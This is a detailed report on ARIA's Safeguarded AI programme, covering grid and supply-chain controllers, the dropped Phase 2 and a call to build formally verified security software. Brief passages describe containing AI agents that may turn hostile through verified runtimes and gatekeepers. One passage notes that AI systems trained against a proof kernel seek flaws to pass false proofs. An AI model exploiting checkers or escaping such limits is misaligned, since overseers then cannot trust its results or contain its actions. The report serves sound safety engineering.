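Teams had to write their models and specifications by hand or find existing ones. ARIA promised to tailor the programme's AI systems to these problems, so the curricula would also have been the benchmark for the machine-learning area.

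In Phase 2, two to four full-time teams would have shared a further £8.2 million or £8.4 million (ARIA gave both figures). Each team would have worked on a different application, using the programme's AI tools to write bigger models faster, and built a proof of concept and then a product. ARIA planned to choose the teams in early 2026 based on the Phase 1 results and to let newcomers apply too.

### A thousand homes on one network

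The project with the clearest measured result is SAGEflex, led by Thomas Morstyn at Oxford with the AI researcher Jakob Foerster. Britain expects millions more electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. They will overload local networks if they all draw power at once, but staggering their use can do the work of several large power stations. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, a single control room could not direct them all because it would need too many calculations and messages. The team gives every device its own small controller and trains all the controllers together in simulation. Network operators have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees.

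*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) tests a version with 1,000 homes on a standard test network. A third of the homes have a battery, a third a heat pump and a third a small generator. Every 15 minutes, each home's controller reads eight numbers, such as the time, the electricity price, the battery's charge and the voltage at the house, and sets the power of its device. It receives no messages from other homes.

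The world model has two layers of equations. The first describes each device. The team fitted battery efficiency curves to measurements, because a real battery wastes more energy at low power, but simplified how batteries age. The second layer describes the network and gives the voltage at every point from the power that all the homes draw or export. The simulation uses real records of household demand, sunshine and temperature, along with prices from a British tariff that changes every half hour.

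The specification mainly requires that the voltage stay between 95% and 105% of its normal value, and that each battery and heat pump end the day with enough charge or warmth for the next one. Some other limits hold automatically. For example, a battery in the model stops charging when it is full. The controllers have to learn to stay within the rest. Training penalises each broken limit and raises the penalty while the breaches continue.

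The slow part of training is working out how a small change in each home's power would alter the voltages. Zhou and colleagues calculate this once and reuse it for 80 small updates, keeping the controllers close to the point where the calculation is accurate. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than recalculating at every update.

On one test day, controllers trained without the voltage penalty followed the price. At the afternoon peak they pushed so much power into the network that the voltage reached 108.6% of normal, 3.6 percentage points above the 105% limit. With the penalty, the voltage peaked at just under 106%, about one point above the limit, and the day's operating cost rose by 6%, from $4,452 to $4,724. Over a month of days not used in training, costs were about 12% below a baseline in which batteries sit idle, heat pumps hold a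 constant temperature and generators always run at full power.

That baseline is easy to beat, because someone with a battery and a variable tariff is unlikely to leave the battery idle. ARIA had asked for comparisons with current practice, which would be a harder test.

The penalty did not guarantee that voltages would stay within the limit. Electricity networks carry power on three phases, which behave almost like three linked networks. Without the penalty, two phases exceeded the limit and the third peaked at 104.9%, just within it. With the penalty, the third phase reached 105.5%, so all three exceeded the limit. The training reduced the worst breach by moving some of the strain to the third phase.

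A cautious rule makes it easy to guarantee a safe voltage. Suppose 100 homes share a line, and each kilowatt exported raises the voltage at the far end by about 0.02% of normal. If the voltage can rise by 5% before reaching its limit, the homes can export 250 kilowatts between them. Capping each home at 2.5 kilowatts therefore keeps the voltage within the limit even if they all export at once. But the cap also stops a home with a 5-kilowatt generator from exporting its full output on days when its neighbours export nothing. Controllers that react to prices and local voltage can avoid this waste, but someone then has to prove that together they keep the voltage within the limit. The 1,000 devices have at least 1,000 changing quantities between them, such as charge or temperature, while the neural certificates for noisy systems described earlier covered two.

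PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page, from Morstyn's laboratory, lists this method as one of the project's two key outputs. The other concerns data centres. When a power station fails, the frequency of the whole grid drops, and the grid operator pays suppliers and large users to adjust their power within a second. In *Grid-Intelligent AI Data Centres for Primary Response* (2026), Zhou and Morstyn had an AI controller provide this service by limiting the power of a data centre's chips. Oxford University Innovation, the university's licensing company, is offering the same idea to industry. According to its *GridFlexDC*, the service would interrupt computing very little, since Britain's grid used less than 1% of such capacity in 2024. The key outputs do not include the project's third objective, connecting its software to ARIA's gatekeeper.

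### Medicine supply chains

HASH, the startup that also builds the programme's interface, leads SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains. Its partners at Oxford are the groups of Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker. Medicines are harder to move than most goods. Approvals and labels differ between countries, so a company often can't send surplus stock from one country to another, even when the product is chemically identical. A mistake in the paperwork can hold up a whole batch.

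HASH began by interviewing people about how they do their jobs. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) gave early findings from more than 35 interviews. By the end of 2025 the team had held over 100, with more than 80 professionals at over 40 companies. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes an industry in which large software systems hold the records, but specialists make the decisions in meetings and use spreadsheets for what the systems don't cover. The reasons for their decisions mostly go unrecorded.

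Views on AI varied widely, and company size did not explain the difference. Some firms wanted supply chains that run themselves, while others used AI to draft the minutes of meetings. Most people did not want full automation soon, preferring to check a recommendation, change it and then approve it. When they could not see the reasoning behind a recommendation, they often repeated the analysis by hand, which added work.

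With Oxford and other Creators, HASH turned the processes it had documented into a library of mathematical models. The plan in HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) included models of launching a new product, deciding how much spare stock to hold, and dealing with a shipment that gets too warm. HASH also generated synthetic data, so that developers could build prototypes without a company's private records. It then described six uses in detail:

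| Use | What the AI would recommend | Example of a safety rule | Current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments that must stay cold | Another route, or a stop in cold storage | Never deliver a batch that has failed or awaits assessment | Sensors record a breach and staff assess it afterwards |
| Moving a recipe from laboratory to factory | Settings for mixing and heating | Stay within tested limits for temperature and pressure | Repeated trial batches and operators' experience |
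| Outside suppliers | An audit, or a switch to another supplier | A switch must not interrupt critical supplies | Periodic audits and scorecards |
| Production planning | Realistic production rates and delivery times | Do not help one product by harming a more important one | Schedules that assume standard times |
| Capacity over 5 to 10 years | Sites to open, expand or close | No serious shortfall in critical products | Spreadsheets for each site |
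| Sudden disruption | Faster transport, or stock from elsewhere | No disproportionate harm to one region or group of patients | Urgent decisions with old data |

In the programme's public notebook, which Ink & Switch hosts, Dei Vilkinsons of HASH describes a vaccine delivery that is running late while its container warms up. The world model tracks the batch's position, temperature history and remaining shelf life, along with the weather, likely travel times, demand at the destination and any replacement stock. The controller can let the van carry on, stop it at a cold store, change the route or send other stock. It looks for the permitted plan with the least waste, delay and cost.

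HASH writes such models as Petri nets, in which each batch is a token that moves between places such as "vehicle", "warehouse" and "quarantine". A token in an ordinary Petri net is only a marker, but in Petrinaut, the programme's open-source library for this work, it can have a temperature and a shelf life that change continuously, with some randomness, while it sits in a place. One model can then cover both the logistics and the physics.

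The safety rules forbid the controller from delivering a batch that has failed or still needs assessment, choosing an action that makes overheating more likely, taking stock from a higher-priority destination for a lower-priority one, or breaking the approved handling rules. Vilkinsons wants a certificate that, across everything the world model allows, these rules hold except with a small probability ε. Some allowance for failure is unavoidable because HASH's list also requires the system to always detect an overheated shipment, and no sensor works every time.

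The rules need more work before anyone could rely on a proof that a controller follows them. A controller that never sends any vaccine satisfies all four. HASH's general description of a specification includes the on-time supply of critical medicines, which would have to become a separate rule. The ban on extra overheating risk may also be too strict. If a hospital is about to run out, a fast route with a slightly higher risk might be better, and the company, its regulator and doctors would have to agree how much extra risk is acceptable.

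HASH has not reported a measured result for any of the six uses. It planned pilots with multinational firms for 2026 to test whether the solutions are feasible, safe and worth having.

By its estimates, Europe loses about €4 billion of vaccines a year in cold transport and storage, and the industry loses more than $35 billion a year worldwide to temperature breaches. These figures meet ARIA's test that full deployment should be worth billions, but they come from a consultancy and cover the whole loss. Better sensors or an ordinary AI forecast could prevent part of it without any proof. ARIA wanted to know how much a guarantee would add.

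### The other projects

Yoshida's group at Oxford also took part in two more projects. One, which Yoshida leads with Parker, concerns AI in business processes such as approvals and claims. According to the University of Oxford, the team planned to use PRISM, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event over every possible run of a model. Suppose an AI handles insurance claims. Each time it reads one, it pays the claim with a probability of 70%, asks for another document and reads the claim again with a probability of 20%, and passes it to a person with a probability of 10%. The chance x that a person eventually sees the claim satisfies

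x = 0.1 + 0.2x,

so x is 12.5%. A firm that requires a person to see at least one claim in ten would accept this AI. PRISM solves much larger sets of equations of this kind.

The group's other partner is Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the two want software that recommends how to design a trial and backs its recommendations with mathematical proof. Lindus expects the software to shorten trial preparation and reduce errors.

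Simon Burton's team at York worked on driverless cars. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) put the grant at £460,000. Engineers know how to argue that a narrow component, such as one that recognises objects, is safe enough. The team wanted to use simulation to find out what changes when a general AI model takes over more of the driving. It also planned to write a safety case (a structured argument with evidence that regulators can examine) that fits existing car standards.

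Mind Foundry, an AI company, worked with the engineering firm WSP on old bridges. According to Mind Foundry's *Digital Custodians for Ageing Infrastructure*, Britain spends £1.5 billion a year maintaining 100,000 road and rail structures, which are over 50 years old on average. The partners imagine AI agents that track each structure's condition, forecast its decay and plan repairs. Their task for ARIA was to set out a curriculum of such uses. Saving a tenth of the maintenance bill would be worth £150 million a year, which has a present value of £2.8 billion at the discount rate in Dalrymple's game model. Mind Foundry already sells an inspection tool, which it says cut WSP's costs by 48% over an asset's life. That tool has no formal guarantee, so the extra value of a certified agent would have to come from decisions that engineers would not otherwise hand over, such as postponing a repair.

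Net AI's project aims to save energy in radio access networks, the masts and equipment that connect phones. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, listed it as active in April 2026. The drug company AstraZeneca has a joint project with Birmingham.

The table covers eight of the nine projects.

| Domain | Lead | Partner | Output, finished or promised | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine supply chains (SAILS) | HASH | University of Oxford | Interviews, model library, synthetic data, six uses | Pilots due in 2026 |
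| Home energy devices (SAGEflex) | Thomas Morstyn, University of Oxford | Jakob Foerster's laboratory | Training method for 1,000 devices; control of data-centre power | Ended 26 May 2026 |
| Business processes (BPAI) | Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, University of Oxford | Companies | Promised: a way to verify automated processes, with benchmarks | Phase 1 award, 2025 |
| Clinical trial design | Lindus Health | Yoshida's group | Promised: recommendations with proofs | Phase 1 award, 2025 |
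| Driverless cars (SAFER-ADS) | Simon Burton, University of York | Regulators and car industry | Promised: simulations and a safety case | Phase 1 award, 2025 |
| Bridges and other structures | Mind Foundry | WSP | Promised: curriculum of uses | Phase 1 award, 2025 |
| Mobile phone networks | Net AI | | Promised: energy savings | Active in April 2026 |
| Pharmaceuticals | AstraZeneca and University of Birmingham | | | Active, to 30 November 2027 |

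### The price of a model and the price of a proof

The two projects with the most published detail ran into different obstacles. The grid project lacks the proof, although engineers have had the equations for decades and training took 15 minutes. In the medicine supply chain project, a year of interviews produced a library of models, and methods for checking Petri nets already exist. But HASH still lacks the companies' real data, so nobody can tell whether the models fit.

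HASH found that getting usable data was the most consistent barrier. Some factory machines don't share their records with other systems. Suppliers may refuse to share data, or their contracts may forbid it. Some companies were in the middle of replacing their main business software and had no time for pilots. HASH responded by choosing pilots that involved clear decisions and needed little new hardware, and by giving partners its own platform for free.

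HASH recommends a six-step path to deployment. A company first joins up its data, documents how it makes decisions, sets up monitoring and adds forecasts. At the fifth step an AI recommends actions within safety rules, and at the sixth it acts alone, so most of the work comes before there is anything to certify. HASH argues that each early step pays for itself. This is probably true, but it also means that a company could stop at step four and keep much of the benefit.

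A simple example shows why the model is worth the effort. A van's cooling fails when its vaccines are at 5°C and the air outside is at 25°C. The vaccines must stay below 8°C. In the world model, their temperature rises each hour by about 2% of the remaining gap to the outside air, so they reach 8°C after 8.1 hours. The journey takes 7 hours, but a customs delay has a 2% chance of stretching it to 12. If the van carries on, the chance of overheating is therefore 2%, and a company that accepts a risk of up to 5% would let it continue.

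Suppose the container is slightly worse than its description and the rate is 2.5%. The batch then reaches 8°C after 6.5 hours, and every such journey fails. Checking the first answer takes a line of arithmetic, but finding the right rate means testing that type of container in hot weather and asking the drivers whether they ever open the doors on the way.

Software can build some models more cheaply. Adrián Puerto Aubel, who works with Yoshida, points out that programs can derive Petri nets from a company's records, a technique called process mining. It works for events that a system records. But HASH heard that planners often correct their software by hand, for instance because the pandemic still distorts its forecasts, and the reasons are rarely recorded in a database.

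The grid model took little work to build, partly because the network was a published, artificial example. Zhou and colleagues assume that users of their method have an accurate model of the local network. In 2024 ARIA suggested that applicants might work on keeping such models up to date as people install solar panels. A real operator would also have to know which phase each house is on, so both the model and the proof would probably take more work for a real street.

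Driverless cars may be the hardest case both to model and to verify. The York team has to describe roads full of people who behave unpredictably, and make claims about AI models far larger than the networks that researchers have certified.

### Why ARIA dropped the second phase

In early 2026 ARIA announced that it would not hold the Phase 2 competition and would focus the programme's applications on cybersecurity. All Phase 1 projects would run to their planned end.

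ARIA had meant the second phase to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI. Companies usually sell access to a strong model through a general chat service, where customers can ask for anything and the company relies on training and filters to stop the model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Under ARIA's alternative, a vaccine distributor, for example, would receive only a certified controller and would have no access to the strong model, so it could not ask the model for anything dangerous.

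Like the gatekeeper plan as a whole, this depended on other developers keeping their most dangerous models off the open market, which ARIA no longer assumed by 2026. If rivals kept selling such models, a company that stopped its chat service and sold only certified controllers would lose customers to them, and attackers would use the rivals' models.

This is why the demonstration could no longer persuade AI companies. Certified controllers are still just as useful to distributors and grid operators, who need protection from the AI's own mistakes whichever models are on sale. ARIA could have continued for their sake, but it also faced a practical obstacle that its announcement did not mention. Phase 2 teams were meant to work with prototypes from the tooling and machine-learning areas, but ARIA had already cancelled the machine-learning area, and the tools were unfinished.

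The decision is weak evidence of how well the nine teams had done. ARIA had planned to base it on the results of Phase 1, but the reasons it gave were about progress in AI, and SAGEflex was still months from finishing.

ARIA said it was considering extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress. The AstraZeneca project may have been extended. The University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3* page lists it as running from 27 January 2025 to 30 November 2027, 20 months after ARIA had planned for Phase 1 to end. The university does not explain the end date, and the contract may have been that long from the start. HASH is also continuing, and Vilkinsons writes that it leads work in the new Applications area on using the programme's technology in real production. ARIA's stretch goal of everyday use by 2028 now depends largely on whether one of HASH's pilots succeeds.

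## Formally verified software against cyberattack

On 20 May 2026, a few months after ARIA dropped the second phase of its cyber-physical projects, Ammann opened a £20 million call for teams that would use AI to build security-critical software and prove it secure. These teams avoid one of the hardest jobs in the earlier trials, which was learning how a real-world system works. HASH, for example, had to interview more than 80 people to understand medicine supply chains. A program's code and the processor that runs it determine what the program can do, and engineers can describe both exactly.

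### A bounded set of behaviours

Attackers have the advantage today because defenders must protect every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. Ammann thinks this results from the way people build software and could change. Her argument concerns "pure cyber", operations that consist of "sending bits through wires" to code running on hardware. An attacker succeeds by finding an input that pushes the code into a state its designers did not intend. If engineers specify the acceptable states and prove that no input leads out of them, an attacker cannot succeed this way.

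A program might reserve room in memory for a name of up to 100 characters. If someone sends 101 and the programmer forgot to check the length, the program may overwrite whatever lies next to the reserved space. Testers can try many names and fix the faults they find, but a proof that the program never writes outside its reserved space rules out every mistake of this kind, including those nobody has thought of.

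A bounded set of inputs can still be very large. A 64-megabyte input has more than 500 million bits, so the number of possible inputs has over 150 million digits. As with the water tank, somebody has to find a set of states that the program can never leave.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the layers below the proof. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it faithfully, and a proof about compiled code assumes that the processor works as its manual describes. Ammann wants proofs to cover compiled code, then the processor's instructions and eventually its circuits, because attackers can still exploit any layer the proof leaves out. She wrote in May that nobody could yet do this routinely. Processor manuals are usually hundreds of pages of prose, and some of their ambiguities become apparent only when two chips behave differently.

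### What the argument excludes

A footnote in the call excludes social engineering (tricking people), misconfiguration, compromised suppliers, and physical side channels (signals such as power use that reveal what a device is computing).

Suppose a water company uses software with a flawless proof to control its engineers' network access to pumping stations. Although the software does what its specification requires, an intruder may still reach the pumps if an engineer approves a stranger's laptop after a convincing phone call, a manager writes a rule that lets every contractor reach every pump, or a supplier delivers a pump controller whose software somebody has altered.

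The exclusions cover more than half of the problem. Ammann attributes 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks to pure cyber. She starts from a European Commission estimate, which the call gives as £5 trillion for 2020, so pure cyber would account for £1.5 to £2 trillion. On this basis she values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more. The estimate is generous because the 30–40% comes from industry reports that mostly count incidents, not losses. Attackers who can't get in through the software will probably also put more effort into deceiving its users.

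Ammann accepts that defenders need other protection against everything in the footnote, and argues that proofs would free them to concentrate on those threats. Some of her suggested targets would also help with them. Verified software for signing and installing updates would make it harder to slip an altered program into a supply chain, and a verified barrier between programs would limit the damage from a mistake elsewhere.

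### At the old rate, 80 lines

Ammann's main evidence that this works in practice is the DARPA project with the crewed helicopter, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its teams used formal methods to harden the control systems of real vehicles. According to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The Great Security Update*, Kathleen Fisher led HACMS before she joined ARIA as chief executive. HACMS is good evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers outside a laboratory, but it did not show whether ordinary projects could afford it.

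The call describes the effort behind two well-known verified systems. CompCert, a compiler, took about six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each may use. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. seL4's developers say the first version alone took 20 person-years and over 200,000 lines of proof.

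Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines took 27 person-years, or about 344 lines per person per year. Ammann expects a team of two to four people to build and verify each component in six weeks, which is 0.23 to 0.46 person-years. At seL4's rate, the team would finish 80 to 160 lines. To verify something the size of seL4 in one six-week cycle, it would have to work 60 to 120 times as fast.

If four people shared 200,000 lines over six five-day weeks, each would have to write more than 1,600 lines a day, so AI has to write nearly all of the proof. The people could not read that much carefully either, so they have to rely on the proof kernel to check the proof and spend their time on the design and the specification.

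Design and specification have to get faster too, so AI also has to help people write and test specifications. If design and specification took only a tenth of the 27 person-years spent on seL4, that work would still take four people eight months, however quickly AI wrote the proof.

Ammann cites a benchmark that Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published in 2025 as evidence of progress. It contains 12,504 formal specifications, and the task is to write a program and a proof that it meets the specification. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of the gap with Lean. These scores are more than a year old, and the benchmark tests only the easier half of the job,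 because the models were given the specifications.

### Build, attack, choose again

The call has two tracks, one for "Blue Teams" that build components and one for a single "Red Team" that attacks them. No organisation can do both. Work runs in eight-week cycles:

- **Weeks 1 to 6.** The Blue Team builds a component and proves it secure against a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker can do.
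- **Week 7.** The Red Team tries to break the component and reports every attempt, with enough detail for others to reproduce any success.
- **Week 8.** The Blue Team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

Choosing a new target every eight weeks lets ARIA set harder ones as AI improves, since a plan that seemed ambitious in September 2026 might be routine a few months later.

The Red Team can follow the Blue Teams' work throughout the cycle. It tests the whole case for security, including the threat model and the trusted computing base. A proof kernel checks none of this, and reviewers easily overlook what a specification omits. If the Red Team breaks a component, the Blue Team learns exactly which assumption was wrong. A week without a successful attack is much weaker evidence, because the attackers may have run out of time.

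ARIA planned to pay each Blue Team £2.5–3.5 million and the Red Team £2–3 million. It expected each Blue Team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. At most eight cycles fit between 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost a team £1.6 million, around half its grant.

Blue Teams must publish all their specifications and proofs, because outsiders can trust a verified system only if they can inspect both. The teams keep ownership of the software, but if a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code.

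ARIA will judge a project's claim by how much depends on the component, whether the specification is complete, and whether the threat model is realistic. It will also consider how the component performs against the Red Team, whether AI let the team do something it otherwise could not have done, and whether the component runs fast enough and is easy enough to maintain. The call sets no pass mark for these criteria. It describes adoption by the people who run critical systems as "the programme's ultimate test of success", and rules out projects that would produce only tools or have no plausible route to use.

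### Who may reach the pump

The call's appendix describes six possible targets. One is the control plane for a network that uses WireGuard, a protocol that connects devices through encrypted tunnels. Each device has a secret key and a matching public key. It also keeps a list of its peers, the devices it may communicate with, including their public keys and network addresses, and ignores all other devices. The control plane is the software that works out these lists and sends them to the devices, so it controls which devices can reach each other.

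Suppose the water company has an engineer's laptop, a contractor's laptop, a pump controller and a billing server. Its policy lets the engineer's laptop connect to the pump controller and the contractor's laptop connect to the billing server, and allows no other connections.

In the threat model, the attacker can read and tamper with the control plane's messages. The attacker can also try to enrol an unauthorised device, or take over one legitimate device and try to reach others from it, perhaps using access that should have ended.

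The specification centres on an **invariant**, a statement that must stay true whatever happens. In this case, device B is on device A's list only if

- the company has approved both devices and revoked neither;
- the policy allows A and B to connect;
- the key on the list is B's current key.

All the lists start empty, so the invariant is true at the beginning. The proof then covers each action the control plane can take and shows that none makes the invariant false. This is the same induction as for the water tank, with lists in place of water levels.

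| Action | Danger to the invariant | What the control plane must do |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol a device | None, since the device still needs approval | Leave the lists alone |
| Approve a device | None, since approval permits more connections | Add the connections that the policy allows |
| Change a device's key | Other devices' lists hold the old key | Replace the key on every list |
| Tighten the policy | Some lists allow too much | Remove those entries |
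| Revoke a device | Other devices' lists still contain it | Remove it from every list and empty its own |

If a programmer writes the last action so that it empties the revoked laptop's list but leaves the others unchanged, the pump controller will still accept the laptop. A tester who checks only the laptop might think it had lost access, but the proof fails because the invariant also covers the pump controller's list.

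The invariant is too weak on its own, because a control plane that never puts anything on any list satisfies it, just as a controller that never started the pump satisfied the village's first specification. The call requires exactly the connections that the policy authorises, so the specification must also state the reverse, that any two approved devices the policy allows to connect appear on each other's lists.

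The lists also have to reach the devices. The pump controller keeps using its old list if it is offline when the company revokes the laptop. One solution is for every list to expire ten minutes after the control plane issues it. If the pump controller's clock is never more than a minute slow, a revoked laptop loses its access within 11 minutes. But a pump that loses contact with the control plane for more than ten minutes drops off the network, and the engineer can't reach it either. Only the water company can decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, which is one reason Ammann wants infrastructure operators to help with specifications.

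The proof assumes that the WireGuard tunnel is secure, which researchers have partly verified with the tools Owl and Tamarin. It also assumes that the service matching laptops to their users works correctly. An intruder who takes over the engineer's laptop can reach the pump controller, because the policy gives that laptop access, but the proof guarantees that the control plane never opens a route from there to the billing server.

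According to the call, most of the practical risk in such networks lies in the control plane, and widely used products from Tailscale and Cloudflare have no formal verification. For the other five targets, the call also specifies what a team would prove and what it would leave out.

| Target | What a team would prove | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Server for SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines | No input causes a memory error, and only a user who has authenticated gets a session | Cryptographic routines, the operating system's core |
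| Server for TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic | Connections follow the standard, and an attacker cannot force weaker settings | Cryptographic routines, hardware, side channels |
| Output path of an AI system | Every output passes through all the required checks | Whether each check is any good |
| Proof kernel | A proof that the kernel accepts really follows from the axioms | The software that searches for proofs |
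| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and files it has explicit permission for | Whether the agent behaves well |

Proof kernels are on the list because AI systems trained against a kernel will look for any flaw that lets a false proof through. The runtime applies the gatekeeper idea on a smaller scale. Engineers assume an agent may turn hostile, so they prove a limit on what it can access. They can do this without a model of the world outside the computer.

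### Eight projects for £22 million

ARIA had intended to fund between three and six Blue Teams. It announced eight projects worth £22 million in the second half of November 2026, under the heading "Can AI help us prove software is secure?" According to ARIA's programme page, the projects cover hardware as well as software, and their targets include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The first of these targets resembles the runtime for AI agents in the call's appendix. The page does not name the teams or include test results. If the projects started on 1 September as planned, the first cycle ended around 26 October and the second will end just before Christmas.

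The eight teams are probably all Blue Teams, because ARIA calls them research projects that target particular systems, while the call offered the Red Team a commercial service contract. The £22 million budget is consistent with eight Blue Teams at an average of £2.75 million each, which is within the range for a Blue Team. It is also consistent with seven Blue Teams, at about £2.8 million each, and a Red Team.

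With seven or eight Blue Teams, the Red Team has more to do than ARIA planned. ARIA told applicants to expect three to five at a time, each working on a different component with different proof tools. Unless the Red Team gets more staff, it will have less time to attack each component, and its failure to break one will be weaker evidence that the component is secure.

ARIA has also kept the call open, now only for Blue Teams, which suggests that it has found its Red Team. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a listing for applicants, gave 31 October as the first cut-off and 30 November as the decision date, with a warning that ARIA might make no awards. The eight projects were public a week before the decision date, so they presumably came from the original round. As of 18 November, ARIA had not set dates for the next batch. A team that starts in January 2027 will have time for at most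 five full cycles.

### What companies had proved by November

Between ARIA's call and its announcement, two AI companies published proofs on a larger scale than any public programme had attempted. Anthropic and Theorem were the first to publish, on 22 October, with their work on 123 libraries.

Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that these libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that automatically tests open-source software. A fuzz test runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted the existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote the proofs, about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about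 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

The first version of seL4 took about a person-year for every 10,000 lines of proof. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's work, since people have more reason to keep their proofs short, but even a tenth of that would be far beyond any human team. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

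Using existing tests avoids most of the work of writing specifications, but does not show whether a program's answers are right. Anthropic went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. Most programs have no such exact description of what they should do. The zlib guarantee does not automatically extend to most phones and servers, because the compiler produces different instructions for their non-RISC-V processors.

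On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) reported in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million for the whole study. According to the EconoTimes article, the main limit is that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library. Proving these properties establishes much more about security than proving the absence of crashes, but the proofs cover far less code.

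Smaller companies are also working on verification. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Harmonic's AI agent fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version gives the same results as the original. Another startup, SF-Tensor, is writing a formal description of the language that Nvidia's graphics chips run. Ammann had listed the lack of such descriptions among the obstacles in May.

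Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which an engineer at Anthropic asked Claude to formalise one of the company's own software packages. A few short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. But the proofs are about Claude's formal description of the package, not the code that people run, so a bug can survive if the two differ. Anthropic's and DeepMind's proofs about compiled code avoid this gap. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people use "formally verified" for many different things, and is not automatically reassured by the label.

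### What public money adds

In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, written to promote the call, ARIA asked whether AI-enabled formal methods could power "a Y2K-scale effort", like the worldwide repair of computer dates before the year 2000. It wanted to know whether proofs could cover important software quickly enough to be useful. Anthropic answered much of that question four days before the first cycle was due to end. A Blue Team would now add little by proving only that a library never crashes.

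The companies' methods do not yet supply the access rules needed in the WireGuard example. No fuzz test contains the rule that a revoked laptop must lose access to the pumps. A control plane could pass every crash test, and even be proven never to crash, while letting every contractor reach every pump. Somebody has to work out the rule with operators and decide what should happen when a device is offline. The operators are unlikely to pay for this alone, because others can reuse a published specification for free. That makes it a reasonable use of public money, and a few people can do it without an AI company's computing budget.

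ARIA can also pay independent teams to attack the software and look for failures. AI companies have a commercial interest in showing that their models write impressive proofs, while ARIA has less reason to hide a failure. The public would gain most if ARIA published the Red Team's reports. Under the call, these reports should be clear enough to serve as an outside record of how each system held up, but the publication rule mentions only specifications and proofs.

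ARIA also funds Metron, a set of tests of how well AI reasons formally about code. Galois, a formal methods company, is building it with the Kestrel Institute and the company Kry10. They want to find out where models fail and whether the cause is the models' reasoning, their training or the tools around them. The tests would help ARIA choose targets and give buyers a better measure than the number of lines of proof, which rises when a model writes longer proofs than necessary.

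The case for building British capability is more mixed. In October the government announced £130 million for AI cyber defence, almost six times what the eight projects share. A minister justified it by saying that Britain could not rely entirely on technology built abroad (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*). ARIA also wants its projects to leave lasting skills in Britain, and the call normally requires more than half of the work to take place there. But the call lets teams use any AI they can get, and the strongest models come mostly from American companies. Britain will keep the people who know how to specify and verify critical systems, along with the published specifications. The companies could also overtake a Blue Team halfway through a cycle, but the team could then choose a harder target at the next review, losing weeks of work rather than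 the whole grant.

ARIA's approach has a disadvantage in adoption. The libraries that Anthropic worked on already have users, and their maintainers can accept a fix without changing anything else, but a Blue Team that builds a new component has to persuade somebody to install it. Operators of critical infrastructure often run old code that they cannot easily stop, so the call favours components that fit around existing equipment, such as a verified barrier at the edge of a network. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that more advanced AI will remove many of the practical obstacles, but not all. For example, a water company would still have to test a new control plane, train its engineers and find a safe time to switch over.

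## Budget, leadership and deadlines, planned and actual

The £22 million for the eight cybersecurity projects is the largest sum ARIA has announced for any Safeguarded AI competition, and it is hard to fit within the programme's £59 million total. ARIA gave that total when it opened the first call in spring 2024 and still shows it on its programme page, although much of the work has changed.

### Adding up the calls

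ARIA stated the funding on offer for each competition in its calls for theory, the back end and interface, social integration, the first and second phases of the machine-learning area, cyber-physical projects and cybersecurity. The table shows the budget as planned in mid-2025 and, in the next column, after ARIA cancelled two competitions, moved £18 million to Tooling and turned to cybersecurity. The programme page gives the total awarded only for cybersecurity, so the other figures are the sums on offer.

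| Competition | Plan in mid-2025 (£m) | After the changes (£m) | Awards known | Teams | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, first phase | 3.5 | 3.5 | £1.0m to three Oxford teams | 22 (10 to 16 expected) | 15 active and 7 closed in August |
| Theory, second phase | 1.9 | 1.9 | | A few on the main project | Planned end was September 2026 |
| Back end and interface | 14.2 | 14.2 | | 3 to 6 expected | Contracts due to end in late 2027 |
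| Extra money for Tooling | 0 | 18.0 | | No open call | Committed by May 2026 |
| Social integration, first phase | 3.4 | 3.4 | | 6 (2 to 6 expected) | Planned end was September 2026 |
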